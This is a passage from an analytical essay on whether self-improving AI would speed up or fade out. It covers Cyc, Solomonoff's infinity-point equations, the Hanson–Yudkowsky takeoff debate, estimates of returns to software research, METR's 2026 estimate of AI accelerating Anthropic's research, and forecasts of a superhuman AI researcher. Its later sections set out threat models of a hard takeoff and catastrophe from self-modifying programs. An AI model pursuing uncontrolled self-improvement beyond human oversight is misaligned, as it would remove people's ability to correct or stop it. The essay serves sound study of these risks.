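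In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues expected this to fall to about one frame for every ten articles, and also said that it would be a sign of trouble if it didn't. But if other programs did no better when connected to Cyc, the reason might have been that Cyc hadn't yet reached the steep part of the curve, so such a result couldn't show that the threshold didn't exist.

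### What happened to Cyc

In 1989, Lenat reported that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, as he had hoped. But around 1990 the team largely rewrote Cyc in a more expressive logical language, which undid some of their progress. By 1995, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions. If the entries of 1989 were roughly the same as assertions, the million assertions were a fiftieth of what he had forecast. The date by which Cyc was expected to learn independently was then repeatedly postponed.

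In *Cyc*, an essay based on decades of archived papers, interviews and web pages, Liu (2025) estimates that the project eventually produced 30 million rules and used $200 million and 2,000 person-years of labour. That was four times the money and ten times the labour Lenat forecast in 1987, and Cyc still had not learned by itself on the scale he expected. Liu judges the project a failure and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

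The number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge a program contains, and it can understate Cyc's knowledge as well as overstate it. Suppose Cyc has 10,000 groups of living things and needs to represent which ones don't overlap, for example that no mouse is a moose. There are about 50 million pairs of groups, but a single rule can cover them all if it treats two groups as separate unless one is known to contain the other. A small set of general rules can therefore support more conclusions than a larger set of specific ones.

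Cyc did have users. Liu reports that military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of its funding before 2010, and that commercial customers have provided all of it since 2016. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs was already using the system, which then had 15 million rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to explain why it chose each patient.

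These are useful abilities, but companies such as IBM sold similar services. Liu found no sign that general knowledge gave Cyc an advantage over ordinary expert systems and databases, and Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. The secrecy makes its full abilities hard to judge. The strongest hint of the predicted speed-up is Liu's estimate that new rules became about seven times cheaper to add after 2015. Liu thinks this could also be because many of them came from business rules that customers had already written down, or because of practice.

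Stephen Wolfram, a scientist and software developer who had built large knowledge systems himself, was more sympathetic. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he agreed "wholeheartedly" that a useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. He called Lenat's use of logic a classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

Lenat may have been less confident than his timetables suggest. *Doug Lenat*, a portrait subtitled "a twenty year bet", quotes him as saying that anyone offered a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. If he thought Cyc's chances were that low, the project could have been a reasonable gamble even though it failed. But he did not include such odds with the forecasts in his articles.

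### "I Heart Cyc"

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what Lenat's career showed about takeoff. Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had made it before he "started wasting his life on Cyc". In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) thought this was inconsistent and argued that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson its author had learned from it.

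Hanson concluded that an AI's architecture, its general design, matters less than people think, and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. If he was right, an AI would need a huge amount of knowledge, which takes time to collect, and one team would be unlikely to get far ahead of the others through a single brilliant design. That would make the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected less plausible. Hanson granted that Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense, so he didn't think it made human-level AI likely soon.

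Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would pass this test, because it would play just as well if its programmers had called the queen G17. But he thought that if Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France became "G203 is the G88 of G41", it would be obvious that Cyc had never contained any knowledge about Paris. Hanson answered that people would fail too, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word became a random symbol.

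Yudkowsky also argued that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson thought this showed little, since computers already did many things that chimpanzees cannot. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best ability to develop first.

The renaming test is a good reason not to read too much into a program's labels, including AM's "Numbers". But it doesn't show that a program can't learn about the world from symbols. Language models process words as arbitrary numbers. If engineers gave every word a different number before training, the model would learn just as much, because it learns from the patterns in which the numbers occur. Yudkowsky was probably right, though, that understanding a word requires a lot of hidden machinery, which Cyc's logical statements did not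 supply.

Hanson's argument implied that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close to its size and scope. The companies that built language models found a much larger source in ordinary text.

### Language models as a test

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. It acquires much of the general knowledge that Lenat wanted for Cyc without anyone entering it fact by fact. Lenat and Feigenbaum used sentences such as "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" to show how much a reader must know. Current models can explain who was flying, why a box can be in one kind of pen and ink in another, and whether Wellington outlived Napoleon.

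Models with broad training can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This supports the idea that breadth matters, and it is much what Lenat predicted when he wrote that the more you know, the faster you can learn. The same ability helps explain why AlphaEvolve can edit programs so much better than EURISKO did. But comparing the two programs does not cleanly test the Breadth Hypothesis, because a model that edits code may depend mostly on what it has learned about programming.

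Lenat was wrong about how a program would have to acquire this knowledge, since language models acquired it without either of the two methods he thought possible. He and Feigenbaum wrote that people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand, because learning would not be an effective way to reach the stage where learning speeds up. In 1989, the only other way he could see was to build a robot with a newborn's instincts and let it grow up in the real world.

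A program can start learning to predict words without the prior understanding that Lenat had assumed it would need to learn from reading. Once it has learned only that "of" often follows "capital", it already predicts a little better, and it can improve gradually from there. Lenat was right that writers leave out what everybody knows, but that knowledge still affects what they write. For example, few books explain that the dead do not react to news, but in millions of stories only living characters react to it.

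His logical form does no better as a way to store broad knowledge. A language model stores what it has learned in its connection strengths, not in separate statements that people can read. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed a large neural net among the elegant solutions that researchers wished for in vain: "If only our neural net were big enough." Language models needed new network designs as well as more data, although they had also claimed that intelligence required no sophisticated new control structure. Hanson's lesson that architecture is overrated is therefore only partly right.

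They had also dismissed highly parallel computers, arguing that a million people could not cure cancer in a fraction of a second because each experiment takes months. But training a language model on existing text is easy to divide among thousands of chips. Their objection still applies to the third stage of their plan, in which a program must do experiments to learn anything new.

Cyc's rules cost nearly $7 each on average. At that rate, adding the billion things that Lenat thought a six-year-old knows would cost almost $7 billion and take about 67,000 years of labour. Language models don't prove that a Cyc that large would have failed, but they provided a far cheaper way to get similar breadth of knowledge.

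They also give little support to the idea of a threshold beyond which a program educates itself. By 2020, language models had learned about far more subjects than any person could study, but they did not then teach themselves. People still designed the next model and chose what to train it on. The Darwin Gödel Machine did improve itself using a broadly trained model, but it also needed its archive and its tests. Broad knowledge may well be necessary for a program to keep improving, but it was not enough.

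Testing Lenat's explanation on EURISKO itself would still be useful. A programmer could convert part of Cyc's knowledge into EURISKO's format and compare runs with and without it. EURISKO's code is available, and so are copies of OpenCyc, a public subset of Cyc that Lenat's company, Cycorp, distributed until 2017. If EURISKO kept finding good heuristics for longer with the extra knowledge, that would be much better evidence for his explanation than the campfire comparison.

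Lenat made his last statement on the subject in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, shortly before he died. They argued that language models produce plausible text that may be false, and that the models' reasoning is hard to inspect. They proposed combining the models with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of an argument and the source of each fact. Cyc could check a language model's output, and the model could generate possible new statements for Cyc.

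This gives logic a smaller and more plausible role than Lenat gave it in 1984. The Google DeepMind agents that improve quantum algorithms already work similarly, with Lean checking their proofs. But Lean can check a proof because mathematics has exact definitions. Cyc would have to check claims about subjects like Wellington's feelings, where the rules have many exceptions and people had to write them by hand.

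## Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades out

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew discovery as a curve that rises once a program knows enough. Two years earlier, Solomonoff (1985) had written equations for a similar idea in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He asked what would happen if machines joined the community of people who improve machines, and calculated when the community's growth would become infinite.

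### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff described the progress of AI as seven milestones:

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth conference | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | In 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store most of the content | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
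| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | Roughly another decade |

Solomonoff cited EURISKO as one example of how far off milestone C still was. He wrote that it had done well in several subjects, but that Lenat had not been able to get it "to devise good heuristics for itself". This is harsher than Lenat's own account, in which EURISKO found a few good heuristics among many bad ones. Solomonoff still counted Lenat's work among the promising routes to a general theory.

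He thought the lack of such a theory was the main bottleneck. Language models have since achieved most of milestone D without one, so he had the order wrong. But he was right that the meanings of words vary too much with context for people to program them by hand, so a machine would have to learn them.

For the last step, from F to G, he used two equations. Let *N* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machines, and *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. Then

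d*N*/d*t* = *Rx*

(1/*x*) d*x*/d*t* = *AN*

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone halve the cost every four years, which makes *A* about 0.173. Together, the equations give

d*N*/d*t* = *A*(*N*² − 1)/2 + *R*

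Because of the *N*² term, *N* becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the time to the infinity point less than five times as long.

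He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes *R* = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

Most of the growth comes at the end. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes about five years to double and nearly ten years to reach 10 times its original size. Growing from 10 times to 100 times takes only about one more year.

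Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He noted that when equations in science predict an infinity, they usually stop being valid near that point. But he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely if computing kept getting cheaper. Earlier price drops had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith.

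Another weak point of the model is that *A* never changes. In the model, twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, no matter how many easy improvements they have already made. The simpler argument, in which speed doubles after two years, then one, then six months, depends on the same assumption. AM's late discoveries show what can happen when that assumption is false.

### A simpler equation

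The dispute is easier to follow with a single equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

Here *I* is the program's level of ability, *c* is a constant, and *k* describes how much the present level helps with further improvement. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year:

| *k* | *I* after one year | *I* after ten years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 4.6 | Each gain makes the next one slower |
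| 0 | 2 | 11 | Steady gains |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | Larger gains, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 2.7 | About 22,000 | Exponential growth, with equal doubling times |
| 2 | Infinite | – | Growth diverges after one year |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because *I* has no agreed scale and there is no reason for *k* to stay the same at every level. Solomonoff's model behaves like *k* = 2 once the community is large.

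A falling hit rate resembles a low *k*. Let *I* be the number of useful concepts AM has, and suppose it tries new concepts at a constant speed. Its rate of progress is then that speed times its hit rate. If the hit rate stayed constant, *k* would be 0. AM's hit rate fell sharply as its stock of concepts grew, so *k* was below 0 during that time.

To get *k* above 0, a program has to find useful things faster as it learns. EURISKO did this briefly in the H13 experiment, but only on a repeat of the same search.

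The table also shows that growth can "fade out" without stopping. With *k* = 0.5, growth slows relative to what the program has already achieved, but the program keeps improving. It could pass human level, though perhaps not for a very long time.

### One great insight or many small ones

EURISKO was used as evidence in this argument as early as September 1998, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would develop through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" because, he argued, each gain in intelligence either makes the program efficient enough to sustain its self-improvement or does not. He expected slow, steady improvement only when people intervened or added computing power.

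He thought the history of AI had followed a similar pattern, with a few big successes among a great many failures. His short list of successes was the speech recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO.

Hanson drew the opposite lesson from the history of human progress. He argued that smarter creatures are better at making any particular improvement, but they make the easy ones first, leaving harder ones. Progress also comes from a whole economy rather than one creature improving itself, and mainly through many small improvements. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long series of large, easy improvements.

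Two days later, Hanson suggested a test. If AI depended on half a dozen great insights, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert. Yudkowsky answered that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. His one-sentence summary of EURISKO was that heuristics which work in any subject can also work on heuristics, and so improve themselves.

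Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring the lesson Lenat himself had drawn from EURISKO. Lenat thought researchers had already found most of the big insights and now had to collect a lot of detailed knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

EURISKO's development supports Hanson more than this reply suggests. Lenat had the insight by 1976, but the first results were terrible, and he needed years of work on slots before it produced anything useful. However, he solved the problem with better ways to represent heuristics, so those years don't show that he needed facts about the world like those in Cyc.

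Yudkowsky also proposed an equation, *y*′ = *P*(*y*), in which a program's rate of progress depends on its own level. The equation *dI*/*dt* = *cI*ᵏ has the same form. He contrasted this with human history, where something else, such as evolution, did the improving. He used his equation to show that comparisons with human history left out this feedback, not to make a prediction, and wrote that he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

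### Hanson's toolmakers and Yudkowsky's recursion

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008. Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until it can suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

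Hanson wrote that tools often help improve each other, but that rapid bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of making better tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

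Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them. If he is right, one AI improving itself in isolation would have the same disadvantage as Engelbart's team, and the rest of the world would keep up with it.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse was not recursive enough, because it made some tasks easier but people still had to think of the next improvement with the same brains. He suggested that things might have gone very differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

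This reply makes EURISKO harder to explain, because the program was recursive in this way. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it could change even the heuristics that changed other heuristics, which gave it a tighter loop than people or evolution had. He thought it stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. It made changes blindly or by simple procedures, and it lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities.

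Yudkowsky's account fairly describes the useless heuristics EURISKO produced, but it explains little. EURISKO did learn some abstract rules, such as the one about leaving AND alone, and they greatly reduced its wasted effort. Yudkowsky did not say how much more insight a program would need, so nobody could use his account to predict which program would first have enough.

He made a stronger claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from 1 December 2008. According to a later summary, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (the debate's word for a hard takeoff) when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

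The equation partly supports this. Small differences in *k* lead to enormous differences in speed, so it would be a coincidence if a program improved at the pace of human technology. But the claim is too strong if people are part of the loop, because they can set the pace by choosing what to work on, waiting for results and adding computers when progress slows.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) clarified the disagreement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking how much more ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

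He introduced the idea with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that the reaction would start to grow between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

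The number for that reactor was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out after a delay. Without them, the number would have been below 1. If it had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two processes can therefore gain the same proportion at each step but grow at very different speeds, depending on how long each step takes.

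Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle:** The return is well below 1. It might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in, for instance. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would bring a gain of 6.908, and adding that gain to the work would raise the next return only to 6.915.
- **Combustion:** The return is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more work, and growth speeds up over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that it was fair.
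- **Explosion:** The return is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest it quickly by rewriting its software or obtaining more computers, without first building new factories.

He favoured the third possibility, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more evolution. He admitted this was a great oversimplification. He also argued that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming or science in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

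Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions about returns precisely enough for historical evidence to rule some of them out. He did not claim to have settled the question.

EURISKO's stall is weak evidence for choosing between Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. Hanson expected isolated programs to run out of improvements, and Yudkowsky expected the same of any program without enough insight. If a program like EURISKO had a 99% chance of stalling on Hanson's view and a 95% chance on Yudkowsky's, seeing it stall would move an undecided person only from 50% to 51% in favor of Hanson. Three more stalled programs, such as Soar, PRODIGY and Perry's solver, would raise this to only 54%, even if they counted as independent evidence.

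Their failures do count against a more extreme view, that making a program able to edit its own rules is enough for a takeoff.

### Measuring returns in software

Economists have since tried to estimate returns from data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents estimates by a research group that studies trends in AI. Its model, with the letters changed slightly, is

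(1/*S*) d*S*/d*t* = *θS*^(−*β*) *E*^*λ*

*S* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is the research effort, and *θ* is a constant. A high *β* means improvements get much harder to find as the software gets better, while a high *λ* means extra effort brings much more progress. The important number is *r* = *λ*/*β*, the return to research effort.

Suppose AI systems do all of the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling their efficiency then doubles the research effort, so *E* grows in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). This is the earlier growth equation with *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *k* is above 1, which is true when *λ* is greater than *β*, or *r* is greater than 1. Solomonoff assumed that ideas never get harder to find, which means *β* = 0.

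Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these improvements into equivalent amounts of computing, and measured research effort by the number of tests on proposed changes. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be above it.

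The middle estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and two kinds of mathematical software. But Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for each field, and none of these results was statistically significant. For the US economy as a whole, *r* was only about 0.25 to 0.32.

With an *r* of 0.83, progress would slow gradually, unlike EURISKO's, which stalled. If *β* is 1, *k* is also 0.83, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take about four and a half years. With *k* = 1.17, they would take about 19 months. The threshold at 1 matters greatly in the long run, but software slightly below it could still improve enormously before it slowed down much.

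The model leaves out experiments, though. AIs doing research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them, and better software may not much reduce the amount needed for testing. Epoch AI also points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let people try more ambitious algorithms. If so, a software takeoff on a fixed number of chips would slow down sooner than the model predicts.

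Later work has not removed the uncertainty. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges include values above and below 1. It concludes that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect, and that historical data alone will not settle the question.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate the speed and size of such a takeoff. One reader objected that the precise presentation hid how much of it was guesswork, and said that half of the inputs for one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The forecast could still be right, but a detailed model may contain little more evidence than the opinions that went into it.

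METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed a more direct way to measure returns, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares what an AI agent and a human researcher each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which the AI is cheaper and above which the human is. Early results from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible were underwhelming, though newer models might do better.

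A horizon like this would have been useful to measure for EURISKO. The program could produce some heuristics with little computing, but after a while an hour of Lenat's time achieved more than running the program for another night. A program whose horizon keeps rising as it improves is becoming less dependent on people.

### One company in 2026

The most direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research now comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data.

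They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The main published measurement, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise.

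METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. AI's share is what matters for recursive self-improvement, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

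Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better methods and because companies use more computing power to train them. If the growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
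2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

She stresses that this is like letting every researcher do ten days of work each day, not like hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

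Cotra's third step describes the same difficulty AM had. AM's search got harder while AM stayed about as good at searching, whereas Anthropic's tools seem, so far, to be improving fast enough to make up for the added difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Still, one year is a short time in which to notice them.

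### A company is not a program

EURISKO edited its own rules while running and could use a new rule within minutes. At an AI company, models help people write code, run experiments and train a new model. The current model doesn't become more intelligent in the process, so the company benefits only when the next one is ready. A similar delay slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

The company also has more ways to get past an obstacle. EURISKO could not usefully change its control loop or most of its operators, and Soar could not change its matcher. People at a company can replace any part of a model, including its basic design, and AI can help them. They can also buy more chips, so they are not limited to what one program can discover by rearranging its own contents.

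For the same reasons, we cannot infer from a faster pace at the company what *k* would be for AI working alone. In the growth equation, more staff and chips increase *c*, while better AI researchers can make progress accelerate even if *c* stays the same. METR's guess of 80% is an attempt to separate these two effects. A single large improvement in tools could also double the pace without leading to another doubling.

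Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described this arrangement very well in 2008. As Hanson expected, thousands of people contribute, and AI improves as part of a larger system. But much of that system is inside a few companies that keep their methods secret, and its tools help people make better tools far more than Engelbart's did. Progress at twice the old pace falls between a flatline and a FOOM, though it could be an early stage of something faster.

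### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figures imply roughly the same speed, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. If the true increase is 0.4, as the comparison with other developers suggests, the same calculation gives 1.3.

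Their forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher". At about this point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They used several methods to predict when it would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good research to do | July or September 2027 |
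| Continue the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The simpler methods mostly extend a recent trend and ignore any further acceleration from AI, so a date in 2027 or 2028 does not depend on *k* being above 1. The full model includes that acceleration, which is one reason its date is earlier. When Lifland and colleagues also assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model's predictions moved later.

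All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both happened in quick succession, the result would be close to what Good described.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of the data comes from one company. The group's models had also underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, so the models may also be wrong about next year.

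In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that current measurements show it will soon automate AI research. Most tests of this ability use tasks whose results are easy to check. The three researchers see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading AI agents had written.

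This is compatible with METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks. An AI that excels at such tasks could make researchers much faster while people still choose the problems and decide which results matter. The speed-up would then level off as human judgement became the bottleneck, unless AI learned to make those judgements too. The rejected papers are evidence about the limits of current agents, which may not be permanent, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models.

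They also argue that organisations and institutions change more slowly than AI improves, which will limit how fast AI affects society. That may be true even if AI research accelerates. A company could develop a superhuman AI researcher long before hospitals or courts worked out how to use it, so slow adoption elsewhere is not by itself evidence of diminishing returns in AI research.

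## Whether a takeoff could have been ruled out in 1981

EURISKO did not take off, but that doesn't show that anyone in 1981 had good reason to rule a takeoff out. Lenat had some evidence by then, because he had watched AM stop making discoveries and had worked on EURISKO for about five years. He had much less evidence in 1976, when he first let its heuristics edit each other.

### A "real (albeit tiny) risk"

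In an online discussion that wodow started, one participant remembered a young Yudkowsky saying that Lenat should have seen a non-zero chance of a hard takeoff when he first ran EURISKO. The memory is roughly accurate. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for designing AI that reliably benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched the program on. No program of its kind had existed before. Yudkowsky admitted that the idea seemed absurd by 2001, but he thought nobody in Lenat's day knew that the AI methods of the time were a dead end, or that small computers were too slow for human-level intelligence.

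Yudkowsky compared EURISKO with the first atomic bomb. Some people on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he mentioned an alleged estimate of three chances in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the physics in a 1946 paper and concluded that it could not happen. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever treated EURISKO as a risk, which he found disturbing. He wrote that its "sole safeguard" was that a hard takeoff was impossible.

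Even a tiny risk can matter when the stakes are high enough: a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 4.5 billion people alive in 1981 amounts to about 13,500 deaths on average. The physicists could calculate their risk because they knew how nuclei react and how quickly hot gas loses energy, but nobody in 1981 had equations for how much one good heuristic would help a program find the next. Yudkowsky was guessing when he called the risk "tiny", since he gave no calculation either.

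### From looking for the code to being glad it was missing

In *EURISKO article obtained*, from December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) called EURISKO the "current record holder in seed AI", meaning AI designed to improve itself, and asked if anyone had an electronic copy of the source code. A day later, he reported that he had emailed Lenat and got no response.

Ten years later Yudkowsky took the opposite view. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a member of the forum LessWrong complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results in almost thirty years, and proposed writing an open-source version. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad Lenat hadn't published the code and that rebuilding the program would do humanity no service. In his view, any self-modifying program even slightly more impressive than those people had already tried had "a noticeable subjective probability" of ending in disaster.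 He thought that if researchers kept making such programs a little more impressive, one would eventually be catastrophic, but he did not know how many steps that would take.

He did not think EURISKO itself was far enough along. He called it "a first step along that path", meaning the approach of throwing together whatever works until a program is smart enough to take off. He objected mainly to this direction of research, because he thought safe AI required precise self-modification based on a much better theory of intelligence than anyone had.

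He didn't say how large a "noticeable" probability was. If every new kind of self-modifying program had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Researchers have built a great many such programs since AM, so a constant 1% risk looks too high. But the risk could be close to zero for early programs and rise steeply for later ones. The risk would then depend on how advanced a program is, and its being new is only weak evidence of that.

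### Replies to Yudkowsky

Several people in the 2009 discussion thought the state of the field was no cause for alarm. One pointed to a 2005 paper from a leading machine learning conference, co-written by Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It tested a complicated algorithm on a simulated monkey in a playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch and a bell. The commenter did not expect the monkey to break out and take over the world, "at least, not anytime soon".

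Another participant answered that humans are far more effective than great apes despite having very similar brains, so the right combination of existing methods might produce a similar jump. This is a good reason not to treat weak results as proof of safety, but it does not show that a jump was close in 2009. The sceptic was right about the next few years. But the same field was producing capable language models little more than a decade later, so the playroom was a poor guide to the longer term.

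Others objected to secrecy. One called it "security by obscurity", a term for protecting a system by hiding how it works, and argued that well-meaning researchers should know as much as reckless ones so that they can build a defence. This would work if AI improved over years, but the defenders might not have time to build anything if a takeoff lasted only days.

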